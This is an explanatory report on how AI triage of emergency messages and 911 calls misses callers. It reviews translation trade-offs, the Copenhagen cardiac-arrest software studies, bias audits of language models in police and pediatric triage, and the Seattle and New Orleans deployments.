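| Option | Likely misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into English, then classify | Few extra in major languages, many where translation loses details | Seconds | Low |
| Classify the original message | Few extra with the best models, many with small ones | Seconds | Low, plus testing in each language |
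| Have a speaker read it | Probably the fewest, if someone is free | Minutes, or hours in a surge | High |

Khullar and colleagues found that translating romanized messages into English raised GPT-4o's overall score from 75.9 to 78.9, and converting them to native script raised it to 80.1. Translating messages already in native script lowered the score slightly. Translation therefore seems most useful when the model has trouble with how a message is written.

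A model's overall score can improve even as it misses more emergencies. When the team had GPT-4o clean up every romanized message and reason about it before choosing a label, its overall score rose by almost 2 points, but its recall for emergencies fell from 64% to 52%. When GPT-4o did this only for messages it had first labeled as lacking information, about a quarter of the total, recall rose to 69%. The same selective approach raised recall from 64% to 71.5% for the other model in this test, a version of Qwen3.

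Even then, the models missed about three in ten emergencies, so there is a strong case for having people who speak the language read the reports. In the invented city with calibrated scores, someone who knows group B's language could spend just under 16 hours reading the 940 B reports that the software didn't flag and find the 20 emergencies among them. That is 47 minutes per emergency, well below the 1,000 minutes the city was willing to spend. But the speaker might take most of a day to reach the last one, which could be too late.

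A sensible compromise is to classify both the original message and a translation, and send the message to someone who speaks the language if the two labels differ or either one lacks information. A message labeled urgent in either version should go straight to a dispatcher. This will give speakers a lot of messages to review. In *Script Gap*, the four best models all agreed on 67% of messages in native script but only 57% of romanized ones, so sending every disagreement to a person would have meant reviewing 43% of romanized messages. Two labels would differ less often than four, but the agency would still need to arrange for speakers before the flood.

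Replies to the sender have to be translated out of English, and errors seem to be more common in that direction. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* compared AI and professional translations of the instructions patients take home from hospital. In Spanish, 7% of sections had errors that could affect care, whether AI or a professional had translated them. In Somali, the figures were 92% for AI and 13% for professionals, and in Vietnamese they were 41% and 14%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese. The two results for Vietnamese don't necessarily conflict, because an error can affect care without being harmful.

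Automatic scores are a poor way to check such replies. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to translate English text into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Qwen3.5 sometimes returned the English unchanged, and the automatic measures gave those copies a perfect score. Native speakers preferred GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 by 1.4 points out of 12, although the two scored almost equally on the main automatic measure. An agency can avoid the problem for the few questions that matter most in an emergency, such as "What is your address?" and "Is anyone hurt?", by having professionals translate them in advance.

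## Does AI on emergency calls miss more people than dispatchers do?

A trained dispatcher is usually already listening to an emergency call, so it is fair to compare what the AI misses with what the dispatcher misses. The best evidence concerns cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Some places keep registries of confirmed arrests, so researchers can go back to the recordings and count the calls in which the dispatcher didn't recognize the arrest.

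Software in Copenhagen missed fewer cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but it raised more false alarms. When dispatchers saw live alerts from the same software, they didn't recognize significantly more arrests. There is very little evidence on which groups of callers such software misses most.

### What dispatchers miss

A dispatcher who recognizes a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving until an ambulance arrives. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that, when nobody had already started CPR, dispatchers recognized 71% of arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* gives a range of 46% to 98% across earlier studies. Some of that spread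 is probably because researchers include different calls and define recognition differently. Still, judging by the three cities, software that a vendor calls "as good as a dispatcher" could miss anywhere from 4% to 29% of arrests.

Dispatchers take longer to recognize a cardiac arrest when the caller speaks little English. The table combines three studies: *Bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Bradley, Fahrenbruch and colleagues, 2011), *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021), and *I'm sorry, my English not very good* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2021).

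| Median time to recognize an arrest | Language-barrier calls in study | Language barrier | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, Washington | 57 | 84 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Los Angeles, old questions | 26 | 175 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Los Angeles, new questions | 35 | 102 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Australia | 50 | 103 seconds | 85 seconds |

It is less clear that dispatchers miss more of these arrests altogether. In Los Angeles, they recognized 73% in both language groups under the old questions, and Perera and colleagues found no difference in Australia. With only 26 callers, however, the margin of error on that 73% is about 17 points either way. Bradley and colleagues studied only arrests that the dispatcher had suspected, so their data can't show how many went unrecognized because of language.

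Even so, a long enough delay counts as a miss. In King County, 64% of patients whose caller had limited English received CPR from a bystander, compared with 78% of other patients. About 9% of the first group and 17% of the second survived to leave hospital. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the survival difference, but a real difference of that size would matter a great deal.

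Interpreters could help, but dispatchers in Los Angeles used the interpreter line in only 18 of the 61 calls. Bradley and colleagues suggest that dispatchers may avoid interpreters because of real or perceived delays. To save time, the Los Angeles fire department replaced its scripted questions with a shorter set in late 2014 and told dispatchers to treat a vague answer about breathing or consciousness as a sign of trouble. In a University of Washington thesis, *Reasons for delays in the implementation of telephone-assisted bystander CPR*, vague answers delayed recognition in 12 of 60 calls with limited English, compared with 1 of 52 other calls.

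After dispatchers began using the new questions, they got someone to start chest compressions in 22 of 35 limited-English calls, up from 7 of 26. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the questions caused this, and Sanko and colleagues note that dispatchers knew the change was under scrutiny. But the improvement is large and needed no AI, so any claim that software helps these callers should be judged against what a better script can do.

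In the same study, callers with limited English made 10% of the calls, although 19% of the city's residents have limited English. Fluent relatives may have reported some of these residents' emergencies, and other emergencies may have gone unreported.

### Software on recorded calls

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran software from the Danish company Corti on recordings of 108,607 calls that Copenhagen's emergency center received in 2014. The software transcribed each call and estimated from the text whether it was about a cardiac arrest. They checked the estimates against a national registry, which showed that 918 of the calls were about cardiac arrests.

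| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (medical papers call this sensitivity) | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Arrests missed | 146 | 253 |
| Other calls correctly left unflagged (specificity) | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Share of flagged calls that were arrests | 21% | 33% |
| Median time to recognition | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |

Because almost all calls are about something else, the small difference in specificity works out to roughly 2,900 false alarms from the software and 1,350 from the dispatchers.

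The software's recall also depends heavily on arrests that dispatchers recognized without it. It recognized 98% of these, but fewer than half of those that dispatchers missed. It also analyzed each complete recording, which could include the dispatcher telling the caller to start CPR. That would make some arrests easy to identify, though the software's shorter recognition time suggests that it often recognized arrests without this clue.

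The software and the dispatcher both missed 136 of the 918 cardiac arrests, compared with about 40 if their failures had been independent. Using them together is therefore less of a safeguard than it sounds. A caller who describes an arrest as a fall, or says that a gasping man is breathing, can mislead both.

CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a page on the European Union's website for the research it funds, reports that the software reduced undetected arrests by 43%. That roughly matches a drop from 253 undetected arrests to 146, but the software was tested on old recordings, so no patient got help sooner. According to the page, the project also started a pilot in Seattle.

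### Live alerts made little difference

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the software in a randomized trial on live calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert or the system only recorded it.

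Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest either way, and started CPR instructions in 65% of calls with alerts and 62% without.

Alerts may still help, since the margin of error is about four points either way and the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of nearly seven points. The team designed the trial to detect a gain of ten points, roughly the gap between software and dispatchers in the earlier study. But the trial included only cardiac arrests that the software had caught, and dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of those. Even if they had obeyed every alert, the gain could not have exceeded 9.5 points.

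The alert also could have saved little time. It came about 20 seconds, on average, before dispatchers recognized the arrest, and they took about the same time to recognize it whether or not they could see the alert.

In the alert group, about 82% of alerts were not for confirmed arrests, so a dispatcher who believed the caller's account had some reason to ignore an alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no explanation for its predictions. An alert that quoted the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", would have given the dispatcher something to check. Blomberg and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

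The number of alerts is a less convincing explanation, because the system displayed only 2,581 in 16 months, or about five a day across the whole center. A call with an alert had an 18% chance of being a cardiac arrest, compared with less than 1% for calls overall. That chance easily justifies another question about breathing under the cost rule for reading reports.

Sending a full cardiac arrest team after every alert is harder to justify. Across both groups, it would have meant 54 more recognized arrests and 1,519 more ambulances on a full response, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognized. That would have increased the center's ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, which it may be able to handle on an ordinary day but not in a flood.

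Asking another question wouldn't catch every arrest either. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already asked about consciousness in 87% of the arrests that only the software recognized. Because of frequent outages during the trial, the software also processed only 75% of calls. It couldn't issue alerts for arrests during those outages, and its recall figure excludes those calls.

### Do dispatchers overrule the software?

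In Copenhagen, dispatchers sometimes rejected the software's correct answers. In the alert group, 22 patients had a cardiac arrest that the software flagged but the dispatcher didn't recognize. This is the opposite of automation bias, which would lead dispatchers to accept the software's mistakes. These dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, who may trust their own judgment more than call takers without medical training do.

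But the trial can't show that dispatchers were free of automation bias. If false alerts influenced them, they would have sent more full cardiac arrest responses after visible false alerts than after hidden ones, but the published figure combines the two groups. About 65% of the 4,283 false alerts were on calls that got a full response, which also suggests that many were for very sick people.

Another risk is that dispatchers will take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The software gave no alert in about 15% of cardiac arrests, and the trial excluded those calls. Dispatchers recognized 77.5% of arrests overall during the trial, up from 72.5% in 2014, so there is no sign that they had stopped judging calls for themselves. But the system showed them only half of its alerts, and other things may have changed since 2014.

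Dispatchers who ignore an urgent alert may not be as skeptical of a reassuring one, because ignoring the alert saves them work, while overruling a "low priority" label creates more. In a surge like the one in Kerr County, they would be especially tempted to accept a label that lets them move on. The Copenhagen software only suggested that a call was more urgent than it seemed, so the trial did not test software that moves callers down a list.

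### How a transcription error becomes a miss

Software that works from a transcript can use only the words it has recognized. Transcription quality is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Suppose a caller says 200 words, including "he's not breathing", and the software's only error is to drop "not". The word error rate is just 0.5%, but the transcript describes a man who is breathing. Another transcript could have 20 errors in greetings and repetitions and still lead to the right decision. Agencies therefore need to know how often transcription errors change the triage decision, as well as how many words are wrong.

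Accents and dialects that are rare in the training recordings can cause such errors, as can a child's voice, a speech impairment, or a siren in the background. A stroke can also slur a caller's speech, and an asthma attack can reduce it to single words. Sounds other than speech can be evidence too. Blomberg and colleagues cite research that found gasping in 55% of witnessed cardiac arrests. A dispatcher may recognize the sound, but a plain transcript would leave it out, and if an AI assistant answers alone, no person is there to notice the omission.

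Neither the Copenhagen comparison nor the trial reports recall by language, or transcription error rates by accent, dialect, age, speech impairment or background noise. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence, a review of the software's mistakes during the trial period. Of the cardiac arrests the software missed, 31% involved a caller who described a completely different condition, 28% involved a caller who said the patient was breathing normally, and 23% involved a language barrier.

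How alarming the last figure is depends on what share of all cardiac arrest calls had a language barrier, which the study's summary doesn't give. The software missed 15.5% of arrests overall. If 14% of arrest calls had a language barrier, as in the Australian study, it missed about 25% of those and 14% of the rest. If the share was 6%, as in King County, it missed about 59% of those and 13% of the rest. If the share was 23%, it missed both groups at the same rate.

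From the counts in the 2019 comparison, the software recognized 85% of arrests in male patients and 83% in female patients, while dispatchers recognized 73% and 71%. The software's results differed more by the sex of the caller. It recognized 87% of arrests reported by women and 81% of those reported by men. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 70 tries, but this is one of several possible comparisons, so the result needs checking on new calls before anyone treats it as a fault in the software. For age, the study gives only medians, which were 74 for patients whose arrest only the software recognized and 70 for those whose arrest the dispatcher recognized.

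Whether the caller could reach the patient mattered more than any of these factors. When the caller couldn't, dispatchers recognized 11 of 44 cardiac arrests and the software recognized 19. Both are more likely to miss an arrest when, for example, a daughter calls about her father who lives in another city.

### Changing one detail in a police call

Newer systems use large language models, which can assign a priority to any kind of call. Researchers can test whether personal details affect that priority by changing only one detail in a transcript. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 15 pairs of invented 911 calls in English and Mandarin. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prioritized each version 30 times, producing 19,800 outputs.

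The models chose from five levels, from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (an immediate, specialized response). In five pairs, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In another five, one version described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In five more, a person in the call was a man in one version and a woman in the other.

The average difference between versions, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous ones, such as a man loitering near a monument. The larger figure is equivalent to about one call in five moving by one level. Of the 330 average shifts, one for each combination of model, scenario and language, 34 were at least half a level, and all 34 came from the ambiguous scenarios.

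The average size of the shift also varied with language:

| Detail changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race of suspect | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Testing only in English would have shown about half as much gender bias as testing in Mandarin did. The bias varied even more between models, from 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

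Averages that ignore direction don't show whose reports get lower priority. When a man left a bag in a subway station and walked away, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 levels in English. The same signs lowered it by 0.233 levels for a man standing near a monument with a backpack, mostly because of a few models. In the monument case, Claude's rating fell by 1.667 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. A stereotype that only made Muslims seem more dangerous would not produce both the increase and the decrease.

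The scenario most relevant to missed callers is one in which the caller has been followed home at night. The AI gave women a higher priority than men, by 0.267 levels in English and 0.368 in Mandarin. Describing the follower as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.220 levels in English. The caller would then wait longer for the police, whatever the caller's own race. Guey and colleagues suggest that training meant to prevent racist answers may have overcorrected, but they can't test this. They also cite research on human dispatchers that found bias in the opposite direction.

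Most of the religious and racial details describe a suspect, so this is weak evidence about which callers the models would miss. It is better evidence about false alarms, which are more serious here than in flood triage because they can send armed officers to someone who has done nothing wrong. The race test also lacks a version with a white suspect, so it can't separate the effect of "Black" from the effect of giving any description.

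The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The team set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so repeating the same prompt should give nearly the same answer. The 30 runs used only ten different openings and closings, three times each, but the significance tests treated them as 30 independent results. The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is effectively based on 15 scenarios. It is still convincing because the gap is large and the pattern held in both languages, but the exact size of each shift is much less certain.

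The test used clean text, so it left out speech recognition errors. It also had no correct answers to compare the models' answers against and no dispatchers sorting the same calls, so it can't show whether the models would miss more people than dispatchers do. Dispatchers struggle with ambiguity too. In an analysis of 515,155 police calls that Guey and colleagues cite, classification was 93% accurate for incidents in progress and 83% for others.

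### What hospital cases can add

Another audit used real patients' notes and reported the direction of each change. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time, such as "requires interpreter at triage", to 352 records from a children's emergency department. They instructed the models to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details.

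The table shows how often a phrase about race or language changed the urgency level that five of the models assigned. A change to a less urgent level is under-triage, which can cause a miss, and a change to a more urgent level is over-triage, which uses up staff time.

| Model | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on triage cases | 3.0% | 1.6% |
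| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model | 31.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 31.5% |

Larger models and medical models weren't reliably more consistent. Further training on triage cases helped a lot, and it didn't make the model ignore important details. When the team added that the child was having a seizure, the trained model raised the urgency every time, while the original did so 86% of the time.

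These percentages overstate bias between groups, however, because each compares a record with an added phrase to the same record without one. Even adding that the patient spoke English changed the original Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 19% of cases. The fairer comparison is between phrases:

| Phrase added, original Qwen2.5-7B | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |

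This model was more cautious with families who needed an interpreter. That lowers their risk of being missed, but it could push equally sick English-speaking children down the queue. After the further training, the two phrases had almost the same effect. A single "bias score" would have hidden that the original model's error favored families who needed an interpreter, the group people usually worry about.

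The audit counts changes rather than wrong decisions, so a shift toward less urgency isn't necessarily a miss. The model's first answer may have been too urgent. The audit also covers only children with fairly complete notes, and it tests only models that anyone can download, which may be less consistent than the best commercial ones.

For emergency calls, the audit is best read as a warning that details a model has been told to ignore can still change its answers. It can't be used to estimate a miss rate. The shifts could well be larger on calls, because a dispatcher may have only a frightened relative's description, while a hospital record contains vital signs and a professional's examination. Eight of the nine models in the main analysis changed their answers less often on tidy textbook cases than on real hospital records, and Guey and colleagues found the largest shifts where the facts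 were unclear. A ranking that is too low may also be harder to correct on a call, because the caller may already have hung up, whereas a nurse may notice a child getting worse in the waiting room.

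## What happened when Seattle and New Orleans used AI on 911 calls?

Corti's software flagged possible cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, while in Seattle the company's software suggests when a caller doesn't need an ambulance right away. In New Orleans, an AI agent answers some 911 calls on its own when they come from near a known car crash. The Seattle and New Orleans systems have been running since late 2023, and neither city has published miss rates for any group of callers. Most of the evidence comes from officials' statements and local reporting, which describe how the systems are designed in much more detail than how often they fail.

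### Seattle: from 911 to a nurse in Texas

Seattle's fire department handles medical calls as follows, according to Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, and Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*:

1. A dispatcher answers, and Corti's software listens to the call.
2. If the software judges that the call suits the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Fire chief Harold Scoggins said it goes by the caller's words, pace and tone.
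3. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller, and faces no penalty for ignoring the message.
4. A nurse at a call center in Texas gives advice, arranges a virtual appointment, sends an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or orders an ambulance.
5. If the nurse orders an ambulance, it comes from American Medical Response (AMR), the city contractor that also runs the nurse line.

The last step, getting an ambulance to the patient, is the weakest. AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances miss the city's time standards. When the nurse line opened in 2022, the department changed the contract so that ambulances ordered by nurses are exempt from both the standards and the tracking. Even if a nurse corrects a dispatcher's mistake, the patient may therefore still wait for hours. Pamela Hogan, who later died, waited more than ten hours in 2022, but that was before the AI prompts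 began.

Seattle and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. The department says it first used the AI only to check completed calls, because staff could review just a small percentage of them. It dates the first live prompts to December 2023, but Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle's dispatchers "real-time" support since 2019.

### What the rise in transfers shows

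In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson told Beekman in May 2026 that the increase was actually 32%. A Corti spokesperson added that it was in line with the department's protocols. Neither percentage came with the number of calls or the periods compared.

Some of the increase in transfers may not be due to AI. Scoggins has described a "rapidly rising call load". If medical calls grew by 10% over the same period, a 32% rise in transfers would mean the share of callers transferred rose by only 20%.

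Both figures also measure how much the department used the nurse line, but the number of misses depends on how many of the extra callers needed an ambulance quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers a year and 1% of them needed an ambulance quickly, or 10 misses. A 32% increase adds 320 callers. If they are like the others, there are about 3 more misses. If they are borderline cases and 5% of them need an ambulance quickly, there are 16 more, and the department could still truthfully report that 98% of transfers were appropriate.

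Corti's point about protocols is somewhat reassuring because the prompts may have identified callers whom dispatchers should have been transferring all along, which would free ambulances for sicker people. However, if the caller leaves out a symptom or the dispatcher mishears one, a call can fit the protocol when it otherwise wouldn't.

Seattle's increase of about a third is much larger than the change the Copenhagen trial found when dispatchers saw cardiac arrest alerts. This fits the worry that dispatchers accept a prompt more readily when it saves them work than when it creates work. The evidence is weak, though, because Seattle's figure is a simple before-and-after comparison.

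The prompts did not achieve the department's stated goal of getting dispatchers to identify nurse-line calls more consistently. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that dispatchers still used the line at different rates. For example, if one dispatcher used to transfer 4 callers in 100 and another 12, a 32% rise for both would give about 5 and 16. More callers would be transferred, but a caller's chance of getting an ambulance would depend on who answers just as much as before.

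Sayre still said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and wanted to extend it to more serious calls. If the software were used to flag serious emergencies, as in Copenhagen, most of its mistakes would be false alarms. If it were used to divert sicker callers, its mistakes would be missed emergencies, and the department should first find out what happened to the callers already transferred.

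### The 2019 warning

In 2019, years before the prompts began, a technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department that experimenting with AI on medical calls would pose equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by traits such as race and gender. She recommended several safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but apparently almost nothing came of them.

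Her memo also mentioned accents and disabilities, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). After the memo became public in November 2026, experts called on the department to suspend the AI until after a public evaluation.

There is no public evidence that the memo's prediction came true, but it is sensible to check for problems with accents and disabilities in software that assesses callers by how they speak. Someone with Parkinson's disease may talk quietly and in a flat tone. A caller with limited English may say "sick" where a fluent one would say "crushing pain in my chest". If the software has learned to associate serious emergencies with agitated voices and alarming details, it could prompt the dispatcher to divert both callers. It could also make the opposite mistake, like the hospital triage model that was more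 cautious when a family needed an interpreter. Only results by group would show whether either mistake happens in Seattle.

### Would Seattle notice a miss?

A wrong prompt causes harm only if the dispatcher accepts it and the nurse then misses the problem too, or orders an ambulance that comes too late. The dispatcher and the nurse are both real safeguards, but they can fail together because both are listening to the same hard-to-understand caller on the phone, and the nurse knows that the dispatcher has already judged the problem to be minor.

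If both safeguards failed, the city would probably not find out from its own records. Scoggins told a council committee in September 2026 that AMR is responsible for tracking nurse-line calls because "they are now out of our system". He acknowledged the gap in oversight, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). In May, the department had no data to share on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers. By September, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but they did not immediately give details.

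Seattle has some of the tools for such an evaluation. *March 2026 Updates* (2026), a city bulletin from Seattle Innovation & Performance, announced software that links 911 dispatch records with medical outcomes. The city developed it with the fire department and the university's medical school. The software should help with patients who eventually reached a hospital. It may be less useful for someone who took the nurse's advice, stayed home and got worse, because that person may have no medical record to link.

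Callers can't easily supply the missing information, because the department didn't tell them it was using software to listen to calls. It confirmed this publicly only in late May 2026, two months after the Seattle Times began asking. Until then, a family complaining about a slow ambulance would have had no reason to mention AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that a person wrongly routed out of 911 has a right to know how it happened.

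Even people who followed Seattle's AI projects could have missed that Corti was listening to every medical call to 911. The Urbanist, a Seattle news site, reported that the city had run 42 AI pilots and listed Corti among the 18 completed ones, with audio analysis of non-emergency calls as one of its uses. This may refer to a separate test.

The department has been much more open about a newer Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* requires crews to tell patients about the software and turn it off if they object. Crew members check the transcript against their own notes, correct it, and check the output again before copying anything into the medical record. This process is stricter than the one the city has described for the 911 prompts, where a mistake could do more harm. An opt-out would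 be harder to offer during a 911 call, but the department could post a notice on its website at almost no cost.

### How the department and the council responded

The department describes its use of AI as conservative. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said "the dispatcher still has the ultimate authority" and promised that the department would be open about AI from now on. Corti said its role is to support dispatchers, not to override clinical judgment, and that it is barred from using Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Scoggins defends the nurse line by arguing that the department has a limited number of ambulances and crews to send.

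That last argument is good, because an ambulance sent for a minor problem is unavailable for a major one. The argument about dispatchers' authority is weaker. Dispatchers do make the decision, but they can learn from their bad decisions only if somebody follows up on the callers they transferred.

At the September meeting, councilmember Rob Saka was glad that humans make the decisions. Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wanted the city to track how long people wait for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time standards for them. Beekman reported that some other cities with nurse lines already do both. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends. Scoggins said the department hadn't asked the company yet, but could.

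Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it was not clear whether the program was good or bad. The public evidence still doesn't show whether it made outcomes better or worse. The case for tracking wait times is strong either way.

### New Orleans: one question for callers near a crash

In New Orleans, the problem was too many calls about the same event. A rush-hour crash could bring in hundreds of calls, according to Carbyne, the company that supplies the city's 911 software. Someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind them.

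In fall 2023, the Orleans Parish Communications District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans's 911 and 311 centers, began using an AI agent for some calls about crashes. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), it uses the agent only when someone has already reported the crash, responders know about it, all operators are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 meters of the crash.

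The agent then tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes" sends the caller back to the queue for a human. If the caller says yes, the agent replies that 911 knows about the accident. It asks anyone who was in the crash or has more information to stay on the line, and tells other callers they may hang up. OPCD logs and records these calls like any others, and says its compliance team has audited them heavily.

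Press accounts differ on when the agent takes a call and where callers go if they don't say "yes". Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, which reprints a Times-Picayune story, reports that callers near a crash go to the agent immediately, and does not mention that operators must be busy. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* includes that condition, but reports that callers who don't say "yes" go immediately to a human dispatcher. OPCD's version, in which they return to the queue, makes more sense because no dispatcher is free at that moment.

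OPCD's explanation doesn't say whether a caller with an unrelated emergency keeps their place in the queue. If they do, the agent's question takes up time they would have spent waiting anyway. If they go to the back, they wait longer because of a crash that has nothing to do with them.

People calling about other emergencies could wait much less. Suppose four operators are on duty, 30 people have just called about one crash, and each call takes a minute. The next caller, whose husband is having a heart attack, waits seven and a half minutes. If the agent handles 25 of the 30 calls, she waits a little over one minute.

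Karl Fasold, OPCD's director, estimates that the agent saves at least two hours of staff time a day, which would be 120 calls at a minute each. He also estimates that the agency is about 40% short of full staffing, so two hours is valuable, particularly because the agent saves that time when every operator is busy. OPCD has not published the calculation behind either estimate.

### Who could be missed near a crash?

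The default protects callers the agent can't understand. If the software doesn't recognize a "yes" from a child, a person with slurred speech or someone speaking Vietnamese, that caller will usually go back to the queue. Poor speech recognition for one group should therefore mainly make that group wait longer.

The dangerous error is a mistaken "yes". A driver who has just seen a second crash around the corner might think the agent is asking about that one. A passenger with a head injury might say yes, hear that 911 knows about the accident, and hang up. Some people with limited English say yes to a question they haven't understood. The instruction to stay on the line gives these callers another chance, as long as they understand it.

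OPCD can find such errors more easily than Seattle can, because it has a recording of each call and can check who said yes and then hung up. But it has published no audit results, so outsiders can't verify its claims about the system's accuracy. They also can't tell whether callers with limited English return to the queue more often, or hang up more often when they shouldn't.

### The Bourbon Street calls

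On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into crowds on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. Fasold told the Times-Picayune that the AI agent answered the first two 911 calls about the attack before sending them to a human. The center classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

The AI may not be to blame for the wrong classification. It is unclear from the published account whether software or a person chose it, and a dispatcher who heard that a truck had hit people and kept going might well have chosen the same one. The agent's question must also have delayed the two callers a little, but no figure for the delay has been published.

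It is harder to explain why the agent answered these calls at all. OPCD's conditions require that someone has already reported a crash nearby, so the first call about a new attack could meet them only if an unrelated crash had been reported within 200 meters. That is plausible on New Year's Eve in the French Quarter. The conditions may also have been looser in early 2025 than in the August 2026 explanation, or "first two" may be imprecise. The call log would presumably show which explanation is right.

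Fasold has said that the agent will never be used for real emergency calls, but the attack shows why he can't guarantee this. Until the caller speaks, the system has only the caller's location, and people near a crash can have any kind of emergency.

### The false story about replacing dispatchers

In August 2026, the Shreveport Times falsely reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of humans to answer 911 calls. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, and worried residents phoned the mayor's office and council members. OPCD hasn't replaced any 911 staff with AI, and the agent handles only calls made near a known crash. OPCD complained that the reporter had never contacted it, and the Shreveport Times later corrected the article.

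Callers do sometimes reach an AI when they dial 911 in New Orleans. The agency doesn't explicitly tell them so, although the voice is obviously not human, according to Government Technology. A recorded sentence such as "I'm an automated assistant" would take about two seconds and might make people less likely to believe the next false story.

OPCD plans to use AI more freely on 311, where about half of callers only want information. Fasold told Axios that a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true of nearly all 311 calls, but the AI agent will need to reliably recognize the occasional caller with an emergency.

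### Which design is safer?

| | Seattle | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | All 911 medical calls | Calls from within 200 meters of a known crash, when all operators are busy |
| Who talks to the caller first | A dispatcher | The AI agent |
| What the AI can do | Suggest a transfer to the nurse line | Tell callers that 911 knows about the crash and they may hang up |
| If the AI does nothing or is unsure | The dispatcher decides as usual | The caller returns to the queue for a human |
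| Most worrying miss | A seriously ill caller waits for an ambulance with no time standard | A caller with a different emergency says "yes" and hangs up |
| Are callers told about the AI? | No | Not explicitly |
| Records | The city doesn't track waits after a transfer | The agency logs, records and audits calls |
| Published miss rates by group | None | None |

New Orleans probably has the safer design, even though Seattle keeps a trained person on the line throughout. The New Orleans agent asks one question about one kind of event, and almost any confusion sends the caller back to a human. Seattle's software assesses every kind of medical problem, and its only live prompts are to send callers to a slower service.

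This judgment is based on the designs, and the actual number of misses could contradict it. Seattle's dispatchers may reject most of the bad prompts, and its nurses may catch the rest. New Orleans may have more mistaken "yes" answers than its auditors have noticed. The comparison also relies heavily on OPCD's description of its own system, while a newspaper has scrutinized Seattle's for months.

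## How can an agency find the reports it wrongly discarded?

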